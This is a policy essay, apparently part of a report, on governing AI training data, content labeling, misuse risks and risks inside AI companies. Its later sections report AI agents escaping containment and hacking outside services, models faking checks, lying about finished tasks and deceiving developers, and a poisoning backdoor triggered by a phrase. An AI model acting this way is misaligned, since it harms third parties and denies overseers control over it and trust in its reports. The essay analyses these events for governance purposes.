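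### Privacy law and website terms

European data protection law applies to personal information even when it is public. A developer needs a legal basis for using it, and most rely on *legitimate interests*, which requires the company's reason for using the data to outweigh the effect on the people concerned. In May 2025 a Cologne appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because Meta had told users in advance and let them object. That protects people who read the notice in time, but anyone who objects after the training has to ask for their data to be removed from a finished model, which is much harder.

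The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly exempt information people have made public. Privacy rules protect people's faces more than their words. Illinois's biometric law made Clearview AI's collection of photographs expensive, and the EU bans the untargeted scraping of images to build face-recognition databases, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

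Website owners can also use contract law, by forbidding scraping in their terms of use. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and courts may refuse to let a website control material it doesn't own. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private version of copyright over posts that belonged to its users. Wallis raises a related open question, whether a notice printed in a book can prohibit AI training. Someone who buys the book in a shop has arguably not agreed to the notice, so authors probably can't rely on it alone.

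### What the disclosure rules reveal

Authors can't sue over the use of their books unless they know that a developer used them. The EU and California therefore require developers to publish information about their training data.

| | EU summary of training content | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026, including systems released since 2022 |
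| What the developer publishes | The main public datasets, the kinds of licensed and user data, and the top 10 percent of scraped web domains by volume (fewer for small companies) | Sources or owners of datasets, approximate size, collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted, licensed or personal material |
| What an outsider can check | Whether a large website was an important source | Whether the developer admits using copyrighted or personal material |
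| What remains hidden | Whether a particular book or photograph is included | Whether a particular book or photograph is included |
| Enforcement | The EU's AI Office, which can impose fines | No specific penalty, so probably general unfair-competition law |

Rights holders want an itemized list of works. Developers reply that their choice and mix of data are trade secrets that rivals would copy. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013 on trade-secret and free-speech grounds, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

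Researchers want disclosure for a different reason, which is to check the data itself. In 2023 a Stanford team examined LAION's public list and confirmed that it included links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the next year. Neither law in the table would have exposed those images, because a summary of sources doesn't let anyone inspect the files.

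But some researchers doubt that rules about datasets suit general-purpose models. The New Mexico bill that Wang and colleagues criticize would also have made developers disclose the "sources or owners of the datasets," and AB 2013 uses the same phrase. A developer that copied much of the web would have to name millions of owners, so it will tend to give a general description instead. It also may not know who the owners are. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the license for more than 70 percent of them.

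The trade-secret argument is strong for the proportions in which a developer mixes its data and the methods it uses to clean them, but weak for whether a certain novel is in the collection. A saboteur could also use a full public list to find websites worth tampering with. A confidential search would avoid both problems. The developer would keep an index of its training data, and a copyright owner could submit a work through a neutral office and learn whether it was there. Such a search is possible, since OpenAI has already let the plaintiffs' experts in the New York lawsuits search training data on computers it controlled, but at present an author has to sue to get one.

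### Orders to delete a model

The FTC can do more than require disclosure. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. The company had to delete those pictures and the algorithms it had developed with them. A year later the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The agency relied on existing consumer and children's privacy laws, so it didn't need an AI statute.

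Those systems were narrow, and their owners could do without them. Courts would probably hesitate to order the deletion of a frontier model trained partly on unlawful data, because that would also destroy what the developer had built from lawful data and cut off millions of customers. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy its pirated files, but not its models.

Removing one source from a trained model is hard because the model doesn't keep it in one place. During training, each document slightly changes billions of weights, and every later document changes them again from that new starting point. The only certain way to remove a document is to train the model again without it. Researchers have proposed dividing the data into, for example, 20 parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. To remove a document, the developer would then retrain only one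 of the 20 models. But language models learn much by connecting material across the whole collection, so the combined system would probably perform worse.

Cheaper methods train a finished model to behave as if it had never seen the material. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried this with the Harry Potter books. The altered model stopped completing familiar scenes, but other researchers later extracted some of the knowledge that the training was meant to remove. Filtering a model's answers has the same weakness, since it prevents visible copying but leaves the material's influence on the model in place.

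A more practical order would require a developer to pay for past use, block verbatim copies and leave the material out of its next model. Because developers replace their models often, the last requirement would take effect fairly soon. Suno's agreement to phase out its current models works similarly. Full deletion should remain available for narrow systems built mostly on unlawful data, such as a face-recognition tool.

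### How labels on AI-made content work

One of the two main ways developers can mark a model's output is *signed metadata*, which is information attached to a file. Under the most common standard, Content Credentials, software records how someone made or edited a picture. It then computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret digital key. A viewer's software can check the signature and detect any later change to the picture, because the change would produce a different code.

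A provenance label proves only who signed the file, not that the picture is truthful. It disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the metadata. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a labeled video from OpenAI's Sora generator to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content itself. For images, software makes tiny changes to the pixels. For text, one method uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary randomly into two halves, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose its next word from one of them, the favored half. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favored half by chance, usually give or take 14. If a detector finds 140, chance is an extremely unlikely explanation.

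Text watermarks are less reliable in short messages. In a 20-word message, 14 favored words is the same 70 percent share, but chance alone produces at least that many about 6 percent of the time. Paraphrasing or translating a longer text also breaks the pattern. Image watermarks survive screenshots better than metadata does, but a determined person can damage them or use an open model with the watermark switched off. A forger can sometimes discredit a genuine photograph by copying a watermark onto it.

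### What Europe and California require

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market to start marking content. Developers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark AI-made content so that software can detect it, as far as technically feasible. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, though satire and art need only a discreet notice. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

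California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, applies to providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the generated content, let users add a visible disclosure and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large platforms will have to show users any provenance data they detect, which addresses the failure that The Washington Post found. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer owners a way to mark their pictures as genuine.

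These laws bind companies willing to obey them, so they will do little against a fraudster with an open model. They could also lead people to assume wrongly that an unlabeled picture must be real. The provision for cameras may be more useful, because a news photographer has good reason to keep a label that proves a picture is authentic.

### Older laws on fraud and intimate images

Most harm from fake content falls into an existing legal category. Barrington (2025) argues in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* that generative AI has changed the scale and speed of such harms more than their nature. For example, swindling someone with a cloned voice is fraud, just as it would be if an actor imitated the voice.

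Robocalls are her best example. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, confirmed that a 1991 law on "artificial" voices covers AI-generated ones. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million, although a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The FCC could fine him without a new statute, but it had to be able to trace the calls to him.

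Intimate images needed a new federal rule. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, and treats realistic AI-made images much like real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal duty. Suing for damages would rarely work as well, because the person who posted the image may be anonymous or unable to pay, and thousands of people may see it before a court acts.

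Someone who dislikes a lawful picture can file a false request, and a platform facing a short deadline and a penalty will be tempted to delete the picture before checking the request. Barrington supports the act's basic idea but acknowledges that it risks being overbroad and misused. Congress could add a quick appeal for the person whose picture a platform has removed, without weakening protection for victims.

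The act also doesn't restrict the tools that make these images, because it punishes publication. The EU's AI Act goes further. From December 2026 it prohibits AI systems, including "nudification" apps, that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission. This ban can prevent an image from being made, which matters to a teenager whose classmates share pictures privately. It is easy to apply to an app with only one purpose, but harder to apply to a general image generator that a user has tricked into making such an image.

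### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on it. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed small numbers of poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models a harmless hidden behavior, producing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

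About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. A developer therefore can't assume that a huge dataset protects against poisoning. The experiment didn't show that the result holds for frontier models, which are much larger, or for more harmful behaviors, and later safety training might remove some of those behaviors.

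Nobody has clear authority over data poisoning. Hacking laws mainly cover interference with someone else's computer, so they may not apply to a person who puts misleading text on their own website. Some poisoning is a form of self-defense. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, to make their pictures harmful to models trained on them without permission. A criminal ban would need to distinguish those artists from saboteurs.

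It makes more sense to put the duty on developers, who choose what to collect and can test the result. The FDA can already require cybersecurity plans for medical devices, and the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand data poisoning where appropriate. American cybersecurity agencies have published advice on protecting training data, but they can't make developers of general-purpose AI follow it.

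### Hazardous biological data

Accurate data can still be dangerous. Most biological data helps researchers understand disease and develop treatments, but a small part could help a model design a more harmful virus. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for its genetic model Evo 2. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the published model further. If the data is freely available, one developer's decision to exclude it offers limited protection.

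In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed sorting biological data into five levels, like the safety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open, but only vetted researchers working on secure computers could use the most hazardous new results. The plan would slow some honest work on vaccines and can't recall data that is already public, so it makes most sense for a narrow category of future experiments.

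Existing bodies have some of the necessary authority. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, already protects privacy by making scientists apply for access to many people's genetic records. It could attach similar conditions to grants for pathogen research, but it couldn't bind a private company or a foreign laboratory. The federal program for dangerous pathogens controls who may hold samples, and screening of DNA orders controls who may obtain genetic material, but neither covers experimental data.

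### Different verdicts for different data

Courts can decide who owns training data and how much developers owe for unlawful copying, so existing law is enough for that dispute. If their rulings leave creators without an income or developers without material, Congress can change the law without creating a new institution. Disclosure needs a better rule, which should require developers to answer confidential queries about whether a particular work is in their training data. A copyright office or consumer agency could handle these queries.

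Fraud and impersonation laws cover most of the harm from AI-made content, and the agencies that apply them mainly need investigators who can trace anonymous culprits. AI-made intimate images justified a new rule, which the FTC can enforce. Labeling rules are worth having because they cost honest companies little, but they are not a defense against criminals.

The largest gap in existing law is in data safety. Legislatures should require developers of widely used models to guard against data poisoning and report serious incidents. They should also restrict a narrow class of hazardous biological data, regardless of who funds the research. Health and cybersecurity agencies could enforce both rules, but they would need new legal authority over private developers and laboratories.

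## Which misuse risks can security, health and crime agencies absorb?

Someone who wants to do harm with an AI model usually has to get past the developer's safeguards first, which may include training the model to refuse or restricting who can use it. Then they have to act, by ordering biological material, breaking into a network or tricking a stranger into sending money. Agencies already monitor many of these later steps, and whether a misuse needs a new rule depends largely on how well they do so.

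In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defenses against misuse should come after a model has produced its output, because the model seldom has information about how that output will be used. They give the example of phishing, or fraud by email. A message urging customers to click a link may be ordinary marketing, and the model that writes it has no access to the list of recipients. The email provider does, and can also check where the link leads. Such defenses work just as well against a criminal who uses a different model, or none. But they require someone to guard the later step and to be ready in time.

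### Biological weapons

A model's advice is of little use to a would-be bioterrorist who can't obtain a pathogen. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls several dozen of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register before they hold anything on the program's list, the FBI checks the people who will handle it, and inspectors visit. These controls don't cover organisms that aren't on the list.

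Other laboratory oversight mostly depends on federal funding. Agencies can require the scientists they fund to submit risky experiments for review, but a privately funded laboratory that holds nothing on the list faces few federal safety rules. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to plan how to close that gap.

DNA synthesis screening covers a different route. Many companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. A careful seller compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is a genuine laboratory. If something looks wrong, its staff ask questions and can refuse the order or call the FBI. Large sellers have done this voluntarily since 2009. But screening costs money and delays orders, which puts careful sellers at a disadvantage against careless ones. A seller that turns a customer away also has no general duty to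 warn its competitors.

Legal requirements to screen synthetic DNA orders are weak. In 2024 the White House told federally funded scientists to buy only from sellers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a replacement policy within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. American sellers still had no general legal duty to screen in early 2026, when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department impose one. The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

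AI could also help people evade the screening. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After software makers updated their programs, the
 software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. Software makers can fix such gaps, but someone has to keep testing for them, and no law makes anyone responsible for doing so.

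Until the law requires screening, restrictions on the models are worth having. They do little harm, since few users have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and a mistake could be irreversible.

### Cyberattacks

Hackers need a weakness to exploit, and the usual defense is to find it first. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publishes the details. This works well when the maker can send every customer an update, but less well when an AI system finds hundreds of flaws in free software that a few volunteers maintain.

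Incident reporting is meant to catch the attacks that get through. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issues a detailed rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so.

Europe has gone further with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They apply to makers of almost anything with software in it, from baby monitors to operating systems. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The deadlines for severe security incidents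 are similar, but the final report is due within a month. From December 2027, makers must also design their products securely and supply updates, normally for at least five years.

These duties begin only when someone is exploiting a flaw. If a developer's unreleased model finds a serious weakness in another company's product, the act doesn't require the developer to tell anyone. That gap matters more as models get better at finding flaws that criminals haven't found yet.

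*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The data end on August 31, just before Europe's new duties began.

Some targets also have no one guarding them effectively. Large banks have security teams and examiners who check on them, but a small water utility may have neither. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. The argument for defending at the later step relies on defenses that still have to be built for these utilities.

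### Weaknesses in encryption

A break in encryption would be harder for existing institutions to handle, because no single company could issue the fix. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and banks, browsers and governments all depend on the same few problems.

In July 2026 Anthropic published some AI-assisted findings in the traditional, open way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is moving to *post-quantum* encryption, designed to withstand quantum computers, so it helps to find flaws in candidate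 methods before everyone installs them.

Later discoveries were more sensitive. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the government's post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, had urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption.

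The NSA had also asked for a pause. Two anonymous sources cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stopped their AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement doesn't announce a pause, but it says that the two companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks.

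### What power did the NSA have?

The NSA could ask for a pause but probably had no power to order one. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which doesn't normally include a private company's mathematics. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapon designs, which are secret no matter who works them out, but there is no such law for code-breaking.

The NSA faced this problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish serious work on cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the organizers of a conference that they might be breaking arms export law. The conference went ahead, and the government took no action. The Patent Office then ordered a Wisconsin professor to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison, but it withdrew the order after protests (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary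 Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Such orders apply to patent applications, so an AI company can avoid them by not filing one.

A committee that included the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review of cryptography papers. Researchers could instead send their papers to the agency voluntarily before publication. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved with the authors. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law article, concluded that the voluntary system had failed and called for legislation.

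Wallerstein thought the voluntary arrangement suited cryptography because it involved only a few dozen researchers and an agency that understood their work. A similar deal with the leading American AI companies is practical because there are even fewer of them, but it can't stop a major breakthrough from a laboratory in another country.

The Commerce Department has stronger powers. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government believed that a way around Fable's safeguards could help someone build a cyber weapon, while Anthropic said the method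 had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. The department lifted the controls at the end of June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The legal basis for that order was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the department relied on an export regulation and on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. But Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the department may have been targeting information the models had not yet produced, which by its own account is not a "release" of technology.

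Export law fits unpublished code-breaking methods better than it fits a chatbot, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export. But it mostly exempts published research, so the NSA's request had no clear legal force of its own. The company still had good reason to cooperate, because it had lost its best models for more than two weeks in June.

### Should code-breaking research slow down?

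The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts keeping particular discoveries secret while defenders prepare, but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people can trust encryption only if it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but her argument is standard among cryptographers. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

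The main argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A company may reasonably stop for a few weeks while it secures its computers. A longer pause is harder to justify, because foreign researchers will continue and American defenders will learn less about coming threats. One of Reuters's sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by almost two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates.

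The NSA is now considering stricter rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get a first look at any significant findings. It isn't clear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

Seeing findings first would give the NSA a conflict of interest, since it can use a weakness to spy on foreigners until someone fixes it. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had known about and used for years. Any right to see findings first should therefore come with a deadline for telling the people who can fix the weakness, and a civilian agency should decide on extensions.

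VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves, and he considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill for the job. That is a strong reason to use its experts but a weak reason to keep their work secret, because outsiders then can't tell whether the agency treats companies consistently or stops the right models.

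### Persuasion and fraud

With persuasion, the later step is a person making up their mind, and no agency has general authority over that. The applicable law depends on who is persuading whom to do what:

- If a chatbot raises money for a fake charity, its operator commits fraud. If the charity is real, many states make paid fundraisers register, and they could apply those laws to a company that uses AI.
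- If a foreign government pays for a chatbot to support an American candidate, it violates the ban on foreign spending in elections. Investigators still have to trace the money.
- If a company advertises a product through a chatbot, the FTC can act against deceptive claims. Its authority generally doesn't extend to political argument.
- If a developer quietly makes its chatbot favor a policy, probably no American rule applies. California forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its being a bot, but a chatbot's users know they are talking to one.

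The last case is a real gap, but a broad ban would face objections under the First Amendment, which also protects newspapers that slant their editorials. A duty to disclose paid political messages in a chatbot's answers would be easier to defend. The EU has required sponsors' names on political advertising since October 2025.

Fraud is easier to guard against, because the money usually passes through a bank. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. This rule should work whether or not the fraudster used AI, for example to clone a voice. US law generally requires banks to refund payments that a thief made from a customer's account, but not payments that the customer was tricked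 into making.

### How much time can a restriction buy?

Defenders often need more time than attackers. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories sell security products or AI models, but Western intelligence agencies had given a similar warning in June. The companies also expected AI to help defenders repair weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

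Restricting access to a model can give those defenders time to look for flaws before criminals have the same tool. When OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, it planned to limit the most powerful features to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The head start lasts until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. After that, nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies, and users can retrain them to stop refusing requests. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest downloadable models, and an American restriction wouldn't stop them from releasing more. If Chinese models are 90 days behind, as estimated, and their developers keep publishing weights, a restriction may preserve the head start for only about three months.

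Three months is roughly how long it usually takes to repair a flaw in well-maintained software, but it is far too short for replacing the internet's encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving even their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. Any messages a spy has already recorded can't be protected later, because the spy can decrypt them whenever a method becomes available. Three months is also too short to pass and implement a DNA screening law, which is a reason to pass one before it is urgent.

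Downloadable weights therefore strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case for later defenses in the long run, but they also make unguarded steps more dangerous. Testing a model before its developer publishes the weights still helps, even if the developer publishes them anyway, because health and security agencies can learn from the results what everyone will soon be able to do.

### What each misuse needs

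Preventing biological weapons requires new rules that existing agencies can enforce. Every company that sells made-to-order DNA, or machines for making it, should have to screen orders and customers, and the Commerce Department could check that they do. Health agencies should also be able to inspect privately funded laboratories that do especially dangerous work. Restrictions on AI models are also needed, at least until those rules are working.

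To handle ordinary cyberattacks, existing agencies mainly need more staff and powers, particularly over utilities that nobody inspects. They also need one new rule requiring AI developers to promptly report serious flaws their models find in other people's software.

Weaknesses in encryption need a narrow statute. The NSA has the expertise, but Congress should decide when a company must report a weakness it finds, how long the government can ask it to wait, and who hears an appeal. The current arrangement depends on the goodwill of a few American companies, and no court has had a chance to examine it.

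Existing law is enough for most political persuasion, because most of it is lawful speech, but paid messages inside chatbots justify a disclosure rule. Criminal law is adequate for fraud, but the United States should adopt something like Britain's reimbursement rule, which US banking regulators could enforce.

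## Which risks arise inside AI companies before any existing institution has a say?

Most laws that cover AI apply only when a company deals with someone outside it. Product liability requires a product, consumer law requires a consumer, and a licensing board can act only when someone offers professional services to the public. But developers often use their most capable models internally before selling them, and they may never sell some of them.

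Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, counts AI companies' internal use of their own models among the least governed uses of AI. The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers while they are building a general-purpose model, but it largely leaves out tools that a company never intends to put on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses risks under EU and California law, covers models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

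### Liability without a sale

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on online message boards. The model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability doesn't apply, because the developer never sold or distributed the model. Courts have extended product liability to leased goods, but in those cases a company had still handed something over for business reasons. Negligence does apply, because anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury generally has to take reasonable care, even without a sale.

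The injured brother could therefore sue if he found out that a model was involved. A company whose systems the model had broken into would have a weaker claim, as with other intrusions that cause no damage. Neither could act earlier, when the developer was deciding how closely to watch the model.

### What can go wrong before release

Someone might steal a model's weights. The thief would get the result of an expensive training run almost for free and could remove the safeguards. Criminal law punishes the thief. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. But no general federal rule sets how well a private developer must guard its weights. OpenAI staff brought armed guards and locked metal briefcases when they delivered a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Ramakrishnan notes, but the company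 mostly decides for itself how carefully to guard the copies on its own computers. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a developer carelessly let an employee steal a dangerous model and people died, their families could sue the developer for negligence but not under product liability.

Developers also use AI to speed up AI research, and several hope to automate it completely. Models already write code, run experiments and test other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most of the company's security work, including defending it against other models. If a model with a hidden flaw helps train and test its successor, it could pass the flaw on, and people may have less time to notice as the work gets faster. A regulator whose authority began at release would see only the finished model.

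Research can also involve far more activity than a customer would pay for. OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. The company gives this as one reason for its strict controls on research. Another is that models in training haven't yet had the safety training and reviews that come before release.

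### How real is loss of control?

A developer could lose the ability to stop or correct an AI system even if the system is neither conscious nor hostile. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. If a model completes a task by breaking a rule and the grading software doesn't detect it, the reward makes similar rule-breaking more likely. This becomes more worrying as developers train models on longer tasks that reward careful planning, because getting more access or avoiding supervision could help with almost any long task.

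Some evidence for this comes from inside the companies. According to a report that Ramakrishnan quotes, developers told the evaluation group METR that their models had evaded constraints, faked checks of their own work and lied about finishing tasks. In artificial experiments, models have also attempted blackmail and murder. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to interpret those experiments, and critics have found problems with their methods.

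The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence because nobody staged it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet but got out. Employees noticed and cleaned up the affected system, but two days later the agents broke out again unnoticed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked into Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026).

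The incident shows that a model can get past its limits more than once before its developer reacts, and the harm to Hugging Face didn't depend on the agents' motives. It doesn't show that a model has long-term aims of its own. The agents were trying to do well on a hacking test, so hacking was hardly a surprise, and a writer for TechRadar argued that such models are doing exactly what their developers designed them to do. The incident also doesn't show that a model could resist a determined effort to shut it down, since people did stop the agents in the end.

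In a milder incident, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, but only after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was mainly a human mistake, which a routine inspection might have caught.

### Who had a right to know?

Scientific American reported that Hugging Face announced the July attack before it knew whose model was responsible, and that OpenAI admitted afterward that the model was its own. American breach-notification laws mainly protect people whose personal data has leaked, so Hugging Face had no clear right to hear from OpenAI. Australian authorities waited longer, learning only in September that an OpenAI agent had got around the restrictions on a government website for Medicare statistics in June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training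 after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patients' records.

According to TechRadar, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehavior that appears during training. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some safety incidents to the state, but it covers loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

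OpenAI had another escape on September 20. A research model in training found a gap in the barriers around it and sent a question to a chatbot outside the company. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and an employee responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, so the model kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and decided to train a replacement for the escaped model from scratch.

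No American agency had clear authority to order that pause, check the repairs or delay the restart. Those decisions belong to people inside OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of employees recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

During the pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Nobody outside the company had a general right to see those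 results. The federal government reviews new models, but according to Axios the process is voluntary and officials haven't published the details. Shelving a release also protects only customers, since it doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. During research, models now train without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it.

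Internal deployment, when a company's employees start using a model, needs the most attention. At OpenAI, a model that passes the review for this stage can use the internet, read employees' Slack messages and work with the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on the model's good behavior from then on. But outside testing of the most capable models takes place as part of preparing for public release, when employees may already have been using them in their daily work.

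Earlier tests can also miss problems that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a limited group of employees a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and improved its monitoring. Trying the model on a small group first was sensible, but this internal use was part of the experiment, and nobody outside the company had to approve it.

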